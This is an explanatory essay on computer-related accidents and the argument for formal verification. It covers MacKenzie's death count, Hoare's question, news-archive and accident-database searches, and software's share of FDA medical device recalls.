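# Computer-related accidents up to the late 2010s and the case for formal verification of autonomous systems

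## Computer-related accidents, formal verification and the argument that links them

A computer-related accident is an unintended harmful event that a computer system helped cause, whether or not the computer malfunctioned. The term covers both a lethal dose delivered by a radiation machine's program and an airliner crash that happens because the crew misread an accurate but confusing display. Such accidents have killed people in hospitals, aircraft, factories and mines.

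Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a stated property. It is one of the formal methods, which are techniques that describe a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning and then analyse the description. Advocates of these methods often argue that computers have killed people and that proof would have prevented the deaths. The argument now extends to robots and automated vehicles, which have moved into streets and workplaces. In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019) treat such machines as a key opportunity for formal methods to become more widely used.

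### From fault to accident

Safety engineers use *accident* more broadly than most people do. Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), defines it as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and she counts property damage, pollution and a failed space mission as losses alongside death and injury. The dispute over formal verification is mostly about deaths and injuries. Leveson distinguishes accidents from *hazards*, which are states of a system that lead to an accident when conditions around it are bad enough. Toxic gas escaping from a plant is a hazard, and it leads to an accident if people live downwind. A hazard can also arise when nothing has broken, as when two aircraft that are working properly fly too close together.

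*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms commonly used to describe breakdowns. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error.

A hypothetical paper-cutting machine shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. The machine has a hinged guard in front of the blade and a small computer that controls the motor. The programmer forgot the instruction that stops the motor when someone opens the guard. This omission is a fault, and it can have no effect for years if every operator waits for the cut to finish. When an operator lifts the guard too early, the computer's memory holds the command "motor on" instead of "motor off". This wrong value is an error. The blade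 keeps moving behind an open guard, which is the failure. Whether the operator is injured depends on where their hand is. Many such sequences stop before a failure occurs, because a backup catches the wrong value or the program overwrites it before it has any effect.

Other engineers order the words differently. In the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows, an error can be the human action that produces a wrong result, and a fault is the form that error takes in the software. The everyday sense of error as a mistake survives in two compound terms that are important to the case for proof. An *implementation error* is a mistake that makes a program depart from its specification, the statement of what the system should do. A *specification error* is a mistake in that statement, so a program can meet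 it fully and still cause harm. The missing stop instruction is an implementation error if the specification required it and a specification error if the specification left it out. Avižienis and colleagues allow for both, since they judge failure against the system's purpose rather than its specification. They add that people may recognise a failure caused by a specification error only from its consequences.

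### How the boundary of the system decides the cause

The full definition of a fault in that vocabulary is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying a fault involves judgment. The failure of one component is a fault in the larger system that contains it, and an investigator can keep tracing causes outward and backward until they decide to stop. Where they stop depends on the system boundary, the line between what they count as the system and what they count as its surroundings. Leveson points out that an analyst can draw this line anywhere, and advises drawing it around whatever the designer can control. This makes sense for someone designing a plant, but it means that two competent people can file the same accident under different causes.

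Suppose the operator of the paper cutter had taped down the guard sensor to work faster, and then lost a finger. An investigator who examines only the program will find that the software worked correctly and record human error. One who examines the whole machine will find a design fault, because tape should not defeat a guard; the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires guards that are not easy to bypass. One who examines the workshop as well may find that the cause was a manager who set an impossible pace. These findings are compatible, but a database with a single column for "cause" can record only one.

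Real investigations vary in the same way. A root cause analysis traces an accident back to the conditions and decisions that produced it, and its result depends on how far the investigators go and what they can observe. Gleirscher and colleagues cite unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. One analysis attributed a fatal crash to floor mats and sticking pedals. NASA experts then tested the control system and ran automated checks on it, without a conclusive result. A later analysis, based on a code review, found defects in the software and the safety architecture and presented them as the likely cause. Accident statistics compiled after the first analysis would have listed floor mats and pedals as the cause.

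### What a proof establishes

Guarded cutting machines with computers in them are common. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes paper guillotines whose operators must reach into the danger zone after every cut, and reports that microcomputers control nearly all the larger modern ones. The safety requirement for such a machine fits in a sentence: it must never release energy while its guard is open. In logic, with t standing for any moment in time, it reads

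∀t ¬( Open(t) ∧ Energy(t) )

or, in words, at no moment t is the guard open while the machine releases energy.

A program has no direct access to guards or blades. It has a sensor reading, call it s, and a command to the motor, call it c. What a proof about the program can establish is a statement about those two values:

¬( s = open ∧ c = on )

Here is a program for which the statement is true. When the machine powers up, c is off. After that the computer repeats four instructions many times a second:

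1. Read the sensor and store the result in s.
2. If s = open, set c to off.
3. If s = closed and the operator is pressing the start button, set c to on.
4. Send c to the motor.

The proof goes by cases. At power-up c is off, so the forbidden combination is absent. In any later cycle the sensor reads either open or closed. If it reads open, instruction 2 turns c off and instruction 3 does not apply. If it reads closed, the combination is impossible whatever c is. The motor therefore never receives the command "on" in a cycle in which the sensor reads open. This holds for any sequence of openings, closings and button presses of any length, whereas testing covers only the sequences tried.

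Without instruction 2, which is the omission in the story above, c keeps its value from the previous cycle when the sensor reads open, and that value may be "on". The proof fails in this case, which arises when someone presses start with the guard closed and then opens the guard. A tester who checked only that the machine refuses to start with an open guard would have passed the program. EU law requires such an interlock both to prevent a start until the guard is closed and to give a stop command once it is no longer closed.

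A person can check a proof this short without software. For larger systems, *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (Nawaz, Malik and colleagues, 2019) describes two main techniques. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach and looks for one that violates the property. The guard program has only eight combinations of sensor, command and button, but each added variable multiplies the total, and a single 32-bit number multiplies it by more than four billion. In theorem proving, engineers write the system and the property as logical formulas and derive one from the other with a tool's help, often guiding the derivation by hand. This is slower, but it can handle systems with infinitely many states.

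### What the proof takes for granted

The proof concerns s and c. The requirement concerns a guard and a blade. To get from one to the other takes two further premises, which must hold at every moment:

Open(t) → s = open

Energy(t) → c = on

If both premises hold, the requirement follows. If the guard were open while the blade was moving, s would be "open" and c would be "on", and the proof excludes that combination. Neither premise is about the program, so changing the code cannot make either one true.

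The premise about the sensor fails if the sensor sticks or measures something other than what people believe it measures. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and vented coolant. Thomas (2014), in a lecture on system safety, explains that the valve's indicator light showed whether the valve had power, not whether it was open, and that the operators knew only that the light was supposed to show whether it was open. A program that relied on the same signal would have been just as wrong, even if it had been proved correct. Even with a perfect sensor, the computer takes only a limited number of readings per second, so a careful engineer would restate the property to allow for a small delay.

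The premise about energy fails for any heavy blade, because the blade keeps moving after the motor loses power. If an operator could reach the danger zone before the danger has passed, the law requires the machine to keep the guard locked until then, as well as issue a stop command. A proof that the four-line program is correct could still be valid for such a machine, but the property it proved would not be enough to protect the operator.

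A program also depends on a compiler, which translates the programmer's text into instructions, and on a processor, which has to execute those instructions as its manual describes. A proof about the text doesn't rule out a mistranslation by the compiler. Gleirscher and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, two systematic flaws in modern processors, as a reason why engineers find it hard to verify the assumptions about hardware that software relies on. They also recount an older and more radical objection from the philosopher James Fetzer, who doubted that reasoning about a model of a program could yield any knowledge of how dependable the running system is. The computer scientist Cliff Jones answered that researchers verify compilers and hardware too. This is a good answer, but it still leaves a gap between the verified design of a chip and the chip that is manufactured.

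A proof also covers only the properties that people choose to verify, and it does not show which ones they left out. For example, a paper cutter that never starts satisfies the guard requirement, and so does one whose guard crushes a hand.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the case from accidents to formal verification needs five claims:

1. Severe computer-related accidents are frequent enough to matter.
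2. Errors in computer systems cause them.
3. Those errors are of a kind that proof removes.
4. Engineers would have applied proof to the right property.
5. The same holds for autonomous systems.

Nawaz and colleagues state the conclusion about past accidents very strongly. The introduction to their survey lists several failures, including the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, a collision on the Washington Metro the same year, the collapse of the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, and the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) links that machine to six known massive overdoses. Nawaz and colleagues write that all of the failures they list "could have been avoided if the design of the systems were analyzed mathematically", and that the use of mathematics guarantees "100% accuracy".

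The survey lists the accidents to motivate its comparison of more than forty theorem provers, not as a finding. But the claim skips most of the argument. The survey does not name, for any accident on the list, the property that a proof would have established. Its account of the Air France crash begins with speed probes that could not measure the aircraft's speed, so the sensor premise that the paper cutter example relies on failed here. Proof might still have helped if somebody had specified beforehand what the aircraft and its crew should do without reliable speed readings. The fourth claim is that somebody would have done so, which is much easier to grant in hindsight.

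A count of accidents shows little about their frequency without the exposure, meaning the amount of use (hours flown, miles driven, treatments given) over which they could have occurred. The count may also be too low because some accidents go unreported. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest.

Many accidents arise in human-computer interaction, where a misleading display, a confusing mode or misplaced trust can cause harm even when every line of code meets its specification. Some sociologists argue more broadly that complexity makes some accidents inevitable, a view known as normal accident theory, which *Operationalizing Normal Accident Theory for Safety-Related Computer Systems* takes up. If they are right, proving one component correct does not remove all of the danger. Even where the computer is clearly at fault, proving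 that a program meets its specification rules out implementation errors but not specification errors, although writing an exact specification may reveal some of those.

The step to autonomous systems is the least secure part of the argument. An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or other machine that selects and carries out actions without continuous human control. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) distinguish seven levels, from machines whose operator is responsible for everything to machines that never need an operator. At three of the five levels in between, a person must keep some control, watch or stand ready to take over, so human-computer interaction still matters. The right property is also harder to specify than for a paper cutter. A car should stop at a red light and keep to its side of the road,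 but it may briefly have to cross to the wrong side to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2020 that nobody could yet turn the written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check, and that most standards offered little on autonomy.

Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock favour formal methods but leave much more open than the theorem-prover survey does. Their paper ends with fifteen research questions. They ask whether formal techniques detect more of the severe errors than other techniques do, and why such errors would be a compelling argument for formal methods. Their first question is "What is the true extent of computer-related accidents up to 2019", and what the figures would mean for robots and autonomous systems. The only work they cite for this question is a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose count of deaths from such accidents dates from the early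 1990s.

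## Death counts compiled from published reports

Writers on computer safety kept citing a few notorious failures without placing them in a wider record, so Donald MacKenzie set out to estimate how many people had died in computer-related accidents. He put the worldwide total to the end of 1992 at 1,100, plus or minus 1,000. His article appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in 1994, and he reprinted it nearly unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). He called his quantitative conclusions dubious, but people who cited the figure did not always repeat that warning.

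### Which deaths MacKenzie included

MacKenzie counted deaths but not injuries, which would have included all wrist pain from typing. His sources also relied on newspapers, which report deaths far more reliably than injuries, and a death often leads to a formal inquiry whose report outsiders can read. His count therefore leaves out a great deal of harm. British data he cites on computer-controlled industrial machinery show 14 major and 40 minor injuries for each death.

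The word "accidental" ruled out deaths from weapons that worked as intended. MacKenzie also reluctantly excluded civilian bystanders killed by computer-controlled weapons in attacks on military targets, partly because he could find no reliable numbers. He included deaths from failures of defensive systems and from mistaken identity, as when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Brian Martin, who reviewed the book, found these criteria narrow because they omit deaths in computer manufacturing and deaths from weapons that contain computers.

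MacKenzie counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, including pacemakers and industrial robots. He had the most trouble deciding when a death was related to a computer. The computer had to contribute to the death, but it did not have to be the only cause or to malfunction. He included accidents in which false confidence in a computer led people to continue with something they would otherwise have abandoned. He tended to include doubtful cases, reasoning that a critical reader can remove a weak entry more easily than find a missing one.

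Two medical cases show how much judgment counting deaths required. MacKenzie left out the 1992 failure of the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system, which is on Nawaz and colleagues' list, because the coroners seem to have concluded that faster ambulances would not have saved the patients who died. He included an error at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, where staff gave about 1,000 cancer patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1991. They were correcting the dose by hand for the patient's distance from the beam's source, unaware that their new planning software already did so. By mid-1993, 401 of the patients who may have been harmed had died, but many would have died of their cancer anyway. MacKenzie entered "tens" of deaths, following the clinical assessment that the error had caused tens and not hundreds.

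Most of MacKenzie's cases came from the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who had been collecting reports of computer failures in the newsletter *Software Engineering Notes* since 1976 and, from 1985, in an online group called the RISKS Forum. MacKenzie went through every issue of the newsletter for apparent deaths, then looked for an official inquiry or an independent investigation. Reasonably often, a death turned out to have little to do with a computer, and he dropped it. When he found no good report, he usually kept the case and marked the data "poor" or "very poor".

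MacKenzie suspected that a collection of press clippings would miss accidents that killed one worker on an employer's premises, so he separately asked robot makers and the British safety regulator about such accidents. Neumann's contributors had covered robot deaths well, even reporting too many, but had missed many deaths around other automated machinery. MacKenzie could get systematic figures for those deaths only from Britain and France, and only for limited periods.

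### What makes up the 1,100

The exact total is 1,075 deaths plus the "tens" from North Staffordshire. The margin of 1,000 on either side is MacKenzie's estimate of how much other people's judgments could change the total, not a sampling error. Stricter definitions would lower the total, though he thought only bizarre ones could push it much below 100. Correcting for unrecorded cases might roughly double it. The correction could be larger only if he had missed or misclassified at least one disaster with several hundred deaths, which he considered unlikely because Neumann's correspondents followed such events closely.

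MacKenzie sorted the deaths by their main computer-related cause. The split is often quoted as 92% human-computer interaction, 4% physical faults and 3% software error. He gave counts rather than percentages, and these percentages match his counts as shares of deaths but not as shares of entries in his list. The table below shows both, taking the "tens" as 25 so that the total is 1,100.

| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Share of deaths | Entries | Share of entries |
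|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 988 plus "tens" | 92% | 17 | 50% |
| Physical fault or interference | 48 | 4% | 7 | 21% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% | 2 | 6% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% | 8 | 24% |

An entry is not quite the same as an accident, since one entry covers 13 deaths in French factories over several years. Still, the data do not support describing the 92% as a share of accidents.

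Three airliner losses account for most of the deaths in the interaction category. One airliner crashed on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica in 1979, after a failure to communicate a change to its navigation system. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 after it strayed off course, apparently because its autopilot was following the compass instead of the navigation system. The *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Together these events killed 816 people, nearly three quarters of the total. Their inclusion in the count is open to dispute, and MacKenzie expected critics to say that the deaths on the Korean airliner were not accidental.

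Deaths in the physical category are also concentrated in a few cases. Of the 48 deaths, 20 occurred on HMS *Sheffield*, a British warship hit by an Argentinian missile in 1982 while the ship's own satellite transmission was blocking its warning equipment. Another 22 occurred in crashes of American military helicopters that may have suffered radio interference, though the manufacturer and the Army both denied this explanation.

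### How much one event moves the software share

The 30 deaths from software error came from two sources. Two were patients whom the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed. The other 28 were American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, who died in 1991 when a timing error caused a Patriot air-defence battery to lose track of an incoming Iraqi missile. Take the Patriot out, and software error accounts for two deaths in 1,072, or 0.2%. (A reader who works back from the rounded 3% would get 33 deaths, and five after the subtraction, which is too many.)

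Other single decisions move the share in the opposite direction. MacKenzie classified the 37 deaths on the American frigate *Stark* in 1987 under interaction, although one theory was that the ship's software held faulty or outdated data on the missiles that hit it. If that theory is right, those deaths arguably belong under software. The last row of the next table adds a hypothetical disaster in which a programming error destroys an airliner with 250 people on board.

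| Version of the count | Software deaths | All deaths | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As MacKenzie classified it | 30 | 1,100 | 2.7% |
| Without the Patriot deaths | 2 | 1,072 | 0.2% |
| With the *Stark* moved to software | 67 | 1,100 | 6.1% |
| Without the three airliners | 30 | 284 | 10.6% |
| With one more airliner, lost to a programming error | 280 | 1,350 | 20.7% |

One decision or one crash can move the share of deaths attributed to programming errors from 0.2% to 21%, so the share is a poor guide to how dangerous these errors are. It is also probably too low. MacKenzie suspected that investigators missed some software errors because they leave no physical trace, whereas a broken part often survives a crash. The count does support the weaker conclusion that, by the end of 1992, there were very few well-documented deaths caused mainly by programming errors.

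Even the Patriot's place in the software row is uncertain. The engineer Eric Laithwaite reviewed MacKenzie's book for Times Higher Education in *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech* (1996). He objected that the people who ordered the launch of the incoming missile were the real cause of those deaths, and he thought the category of computer-related death was so unclear that MacKenzie should have avoided it. The objection about the missile goes too far, since by the same reasoning a sprinkler that fails during an arson attack has no part in the deaths. But MacKenzie himself did not think the programming error was enough to cause the deaths. Army officials had assumed that no crew would run the system long enough for the error to matter, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

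### Hoare's question

The computer scientist Tony Hoare made MacKenzie's findings famous among formal methods researchers. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) wrote that of "several thousand deaths" reliably attributed to dependence on computers, "only ten or so" came from errors in software. Most of those, he added, resulted from a couple of cases of wrong dosage in cancer treatment.

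This does not match the published study. MacKenzie's total was 1,100, with an upper limit of about 2,100, and he would not have called the attributions reliable. He attributed 30 deaths to software, two of them in radiotherapy. Hoare may have been working from earlier figures. *Dependability Then and Now* (Stavridou, 2002) lists a version of Hoare's paper that Hoare presented in March 1994 in Edinburgh, where MacKenzie worked. Software errors caused well under 1% of the deaths by Hoare's numbers, compared with 2.7% in the study.

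His question does not depend on the exact figure. In the 1970s it was reasonable to expect unreliability to limit the size of programs. By crude estimates, professionally written code reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, any one of which could in principle bring down the whole system. At that rate a program of ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on software of tens of millions of lines, and hardly anyone had proved any of it correct.

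Hoare's explanation begins with management. Companies had learned to make designers defend their work before experienced colleagues at every stage, starting with the specification, where finding a single error could justify all the effort. The reviews caught mistakes and taught people to expect scrutiny.

Testing was harder to explain because Edsger Dijkstra, another computer scientist, had famously objected that tests can reveal the presence of errors but never their absence. Hoare replied that a good test checks the methods and people that produced a program more than the program itself. If a team designs severe tests in advance and its code passes them all first time, there is probably nothing badly wrong with how the team works. If the code fails, the team should find and correct the lapse that let the error in, as well as the error itself.

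Programmers often fix the error and move on. Hoare compared this to swatting mosquitoes one at a time, which should be hopeless but works surprisingly well for software. He explained that a few errors appear almost at once, while the great majority hardly ever do. People use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways, so they seldom meet the remaining errors once those on the common paths are fixed. In his rough calculation, each remaining error appears about once in 5,000 years, and users still report 100 new errors a year. The program must then contain about 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 errors. Correcting every one as it appeared would take about a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth.

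Engineers also protected systems against errors they had not found. Hoare called this over-engineering, by analogy with a beam built to carry several times its maximum load. Programmers checked for conditions that should have been impossible and made programs ignore messages that looked implausible. Separate programs searched a system's internal tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values, which could extend the average time between crashes from hours to months. A telephone network can lose a little data without anyone noticing, but Hoare would not have recommended the technique for air traffic control.

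He also gave some of the credit to proof, which had played a small direct part and a larger indirect one. Research on proving programs correct had shaped the programming languages in common use, for example by showing why code without arbitrary jumps is easier to reason about, and by encouraging automatic checks on the type of value each variable may hold.

Hoare's account weakens the case for formal verification in one respect, because it describes cheaper methods that had already removed or contained most of the errors that users would meet. But his evidence was mainly about telephone exchanges, compilers and operating systems, where an occasional failure is a nuisance. A hundred new errors a year might be tolerable in an operating system but not in a machine that delivers radiation. His answers also all concern the people who build software and hardly mention those who operate it, although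 most of the deaths in MacKenzie's count arose from the way operators interacted with the software.

### Why the low toll might not last

MacKenzie was puzzled for a different reason. Software was full of errors, yet it had killed few people. He quoted a challenge from David Benson, a computer science professor, who had asked readers of several electronic bulletin boards to name a real-time system that worked adequately the first time people other than its developers used it in earnest. They proposed only one, and even that was controversial.

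MacKenzie's explanation was conservative design. Engineers believed that computers were dangerous, so they hesitated to give them control of anything lethal. When they did give computers such control, they added hardware interlocks, backup systems and containment. MacKenzie called this a self-negating prophecy, since the belief that computers were dangerous had helped to make them safe. Computers could also become more dangerous if people came to trust them and stopped taking precautions. He warned that the past was unlikely to be a good guide, because computers were becoming more common, more complex and more critical to safety.

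If MacKenzie is right, the low toll up to 1992 comes from computers that engineers did not fully trust, so it is a poor guide to the safety of machines built without such backups. He later called Hoare's puzzle the "Hoare paradox" and, as Gleirscher and colleagues report, wondered how long the question would remain valid as software became more complex. In one sense it remained valid for at least two more decades. About twenty years after Hoare, John D. Cook wrote on his blog that systems had grown far larger and that formal methods were still not common. But that growth does not show that the systems stayed safe, and a death count that stops in 1992 cannot settle whether they did.

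### Counting from news archives

Neumann continued his collection long after MacKenzie used it, but in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015) he warned that many recent cases were missing from the index and that maintaining it had become increasingly labour-intensive. The index groups cases by field, from space and defence to ships and automobiles. It is an excellent source for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but it cannot show whether they are going wrong more often, because the number of entries depends on press coverage, what readers send in and how much time the editor has.

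A systematic search of newspapers avoids some of these problems. Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014), in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, searched three large archives for English-language articles published between January 1980 and July 2012. They first tested eight search words by reading 260 articles for each. "Glitch" referred to software in 60% of its articles and "bug" in only 11%, since most of the other "bug" articles were about insects or illness. The remaining six words did worse. They therefore searched for "glitch" alone and found 386,381 articles.

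A program then grouped articles into 58,577 stories by linking those with similar wording that appeared within seven days of each other. The researchers read every story with at least six articles and a random sample of the rest, 6,705 stories in total, which took about 1,000 hours. Of these, 3,977 were about software problems, and 47 of those reported at least one death "due partly to a software problem", for a total of at least 1,691 deaths.

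Ko and colleagues extrapolated from the sample to the whole archive. If the same proportion held throughout, about 35,000 of the stories concerned software, and the number of reported deaths would be about 15,000. This estimate is almost certainly too high. The sample contained every story with six or more articles, and these probably included the airliner crashes that account for most of the largest death tolls. Multiplying the sample's deaths by nearly nine assumes that the archive holds about eight more deaths for every one found, mostly in stories that hardly any newspaper covered. The count of 1,691 is more reliable, although it could include some deaths twice, because the program could treat reports of a crash and reports of the inquiry's findings a year later as separate stories.

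The figure also depends on what journalists believed about the cause. The three researchers agreed perfectly when they tested whether they would classify the same stories as fatal, but this shows only that they read the articles in the same way. One of their examples is the disputed Toyota case, in which the Los Angeles Times had linked 102 deaths to sudden acceleration and related problems. They also included deaths from other hazards when software had failed to protect people, such as a 2005 Kentucky tornado in which residents did not receive the automated warnings they relied on. Their discussion of injuries includes a 2008 riot that broke out after a big screen failed to show a football match.

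The Patriot missile failure also appears here, but Ko and colleagues call it a requirements problem, whereas MacKenzie classified it as a software error. Its 28 deaths therefore count for or against formal verification depending on which classification one uses.

News archives are a much better measure of what the public hears about than of how often software kills people. The choice of search word also distorts the results, since a reporter may hesitate to call the cause of a mass death a "glitch". Ko and colleagues found that the share of stories reporting deaths had risen since 1980, but not by a statistically significant amount. They thought the fall in North American coverage of software problems after 2000 might mean that software had improved, or only that journalists had lost interest.

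### Jones and the missing bodies

In 2005 Derek Jones wrote a short piece entitled *Where are the dead bodies?*, which he later posted on his blog, Shape of Code. He argued that if software faults were a serious threat to life, they should show up in official accident statistics. He searched those for the United Kingdom and found no deaths attributed directly to software. He then searched the US National Transportation Safety Board's aviation accident database for reports from January 2000 to August 2005 that contained the word "software". He read all 44 and found none that attributed an accident to a software problem.

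The Therac-25 was the usual example, but Jones was unimpressed by it. He said it was believed to have killed six people, fewer than died on British roads in a day. Six is the number of patients it is known to have overdosed, and MacKenzie counted only two of them as killed by the machine. The lower figure would have strengthened Jones's argument.

Jones gave possible explanations for the missing deaths but did not choose between them. Safeguards elsewhere in a system might be catching the faults before anyone died, which is close to MacKenzie's explanation. Deaths might also be occurring in ones and twos and being attributed to other causes, or going unexplained because nobody could reproduce the fault. *The 520'th post*, which marked the blog's tenth anniversary, repeated his challenge in a stronger form. It said that no accident that killed more than 100 people in the previous ten years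 had been attributed to software faults, and that software engineering had "a dead bodies problem" until one was.

Jones's method can find only accidents for which an investigator named software as the cause. It would probably have missed all three airliners that dominate MacKenzie's count. It also depends on searching the right database. A list of software-linked deaths in the technology magazine eWeek includes the 2000 crash of a Marine Corps Osprey, which killed four people and which investigators blamed partly on a "software anomaly". The crash was within the period Jones searched, but the Osprey was a military aircraft and the board's database mainly covers civil aviation.

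The eWeek list runs to 2003, about a decade past the end of MacKenzie's count. Anyone using it to update his count would have to decide how to treat accidents that software only partly caused. In 1995, an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, and a jury later held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. MacKenzie's rules would probably add all 159 deaths to the total. A rule that required software to be the main cause would add none, and counting only the jury's 17% share would add 27.

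Nobody appears to have repeated MacKenzie's count for the years after 1992 using his definitions and checking each case against an inquiry, as he did. eWeek collected cases without a comparable method, and Ko and colleagues measured something else. MacKenzie published his study partly to show how little systematic information existed, and he called on public agencies to start collecting data on computer-related accidents in every industry.

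## Official records in medicine, aviation and road transport

Fifteen years after MacKenzie's appeal, Jackson (2009) pointed out in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that no government agency was responsible for recording fatal accidents involving software. Regulators do keep large records of faulty medical devices, aircraft accidents and road deaths, and researchers have searched some of these records to find what part software played.

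These searches counted different things. A *recall* is a manufacturer's action to correct a product or take it off the market, and the product may never have hurt anyone. An *incident* is a reported event that harmed a person or could have. Some incidents lead to injuries, and a few lead to deaths. Converting one count into another requires knowing how often a given kind of fault injures people, which the records seldom show.

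### Software's share of medical device recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, analysed 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software failures, which is the most quoted figure for medical devices. In 192 of the 242, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

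The agency used these numbers to argue that companies should check their software again after every change. The numbers also matter to the case for formal verification, because a proof covers only one version of a program. If engineers had proved only the original version of each program correct, the 192 later defects would still have reached customers.

*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) found that 165 of the 2,792 quality problems that led to recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, or about 6%, were related to software. Wallace and Kuhn added the recalls up to 1997, which gave them 383 software recalls to study, and reported that none of these failures had caused a death or serious injury. A large number of software recalls therefore does not imply a large number of deaths. The absence of deaths and serious injuries cannot be true of all medical software in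 those years, since the Therac-25 overdoses took place between 1985 and 1987.

Wallace and Kuhn could learn little from the database about what had gone wrong. Many entries gave the cause simply as "software error", and the two could classify the fault in only 342 of the 383. They classified 43% of these as logic errors and 24% as calculation errors. But they warned that a logic error might have begun in the requirements, the design or the code, and that they could not tell which from the entries.

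Their most useful result for the debate over proof is that, of the 109 failures described in enough detail to show what a tester would have had to try, only three needed more than two conditions. Often one was enough. One alarm stayed silent whenever someone set its limit too high. Other failures needed two conditions at once. For example, one ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was zero and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres a minute. The most complicated case was a drug pump that failed if the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock and the battery was charged.

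Testing every pair of settings on a device takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair with only 180 tests, because each test includes many pairs at once. Their evidence suggests that such tests would have revealed 106 of the 109 failures without a formal proof.

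The result probably makes testing look more effective than it is. Two thirds of the failures lacked enough detail to judge, and a fault that needs a rare combination of events is harder to describe than an alarm that never sounds. Wallace and Kuhn suggested considering formal methods for highly complex systems and listed these methods as one way to prevent faults in how components interact. Still, anyone who uses medical recalls to argue for formal proof has to explain why manufacturers that had apparently not run 180 tests would have paid for a proof.

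Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) used manufacturers' written explanations to identify computer-related recalls from 2006 to 2011. They merged duplicate entries in the FDA's database, which left 5,294 recalls, and compiled a list of 461 words that might indicate a computer fault. Searching for these words produced 4,200 candidates, which they reviewed by hand. After a further search for software updates, they had 1,210 computer-related recalls, 778 of them due to software.

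*Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, by another group, found nearly the same share in the FDA's weekly enforcement reports from January 2009 to May 2011.

| Period | Recalls examined | Due to software | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1991 | 2,792 | 165 | 5.9% | Wallace and Kuhn |
| 1992–1998 | 3,140 | 242 | 7.7% | FDA |
| 2006–2011 | 5,294 | 778 | 14.7% | Alemzadeh and colleagues |
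| January 2009 – May 2011 | 1,845 | 279 | 15.1% | *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* |

The share more than doubled in about twenty years, but more and more devices contained software, so the increase does not mean that medical programs got worse. Of the 1,845 recalls in the last row, only 605 concerned devices with computers. If all 279 software recalls were among those 605, software was the reason for 46% of the recalls of devices with computers. Nobody has the same figure for the 1980s, so we cannot tell whether that proportion rose or fell.

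The trend continued. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, reported in a review of 2013 to 2018 that software had been the leading cause of device recalls for eleven quarters in a row. It also cited 627 software recalls between 2011 and 2015, covering 1.4 million units. Software accounts for a still higher share of recalls among devices that use artificial intelligence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists 113 recalls of 40 such devices, 85 of them for software problems.

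*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* reports 9,639 recalls of "software-related devices". This total covers devices that involve software, recalled for any of 42 root causes, so it includes recalls that software did not cause.

### Recalls compared with injuries and deaths

Alemzadeh and colleagues also recorded how serious each recall was and how many devices it covered. The FDA puts a recall in its highest risk class when there is a reasonable chance that using the device will cause serious harm or death.

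| Faulty part | Recalls | Highest-risk recalls | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 778 (64%) | 14 (33%) | 2.3 million (19%) |
| Hardware | 179 (15%) | 8 (19%) | 4.2 million (35%) |
| Battery or power supply | 70 (6%) | 8 (19%) | 2.4 million (20%) |
| Sensors, displays, connections | 41 (3%) | 2 (5%) | 0.3 million (2%) |
| Other computer-related | 142 (12%) | 10 (24%) | 2.8 million (24%) |
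| Total | 1,210 | 42 | 12.0 million |

Software caused almost two thirds of the computer-related recalls but only a third of the most dangerous ones, and it accounted for less than a fifth of the recalled devices. A battery recall was about six times as likely as a software recall to be in the highest risk class. Recalls of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, show a similar pattern. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, which covers only recalls in that highest class, attributes 17 direct causes to software failures and 45 to hardware failures.

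Software recalls also often have mild consequences for the owner. In 623 of the 778 cases, the manufacturer issued a new version or a patch to address the problem. When batteries or circuits were faulty, owners more often had to give up the device or have a part replaced.

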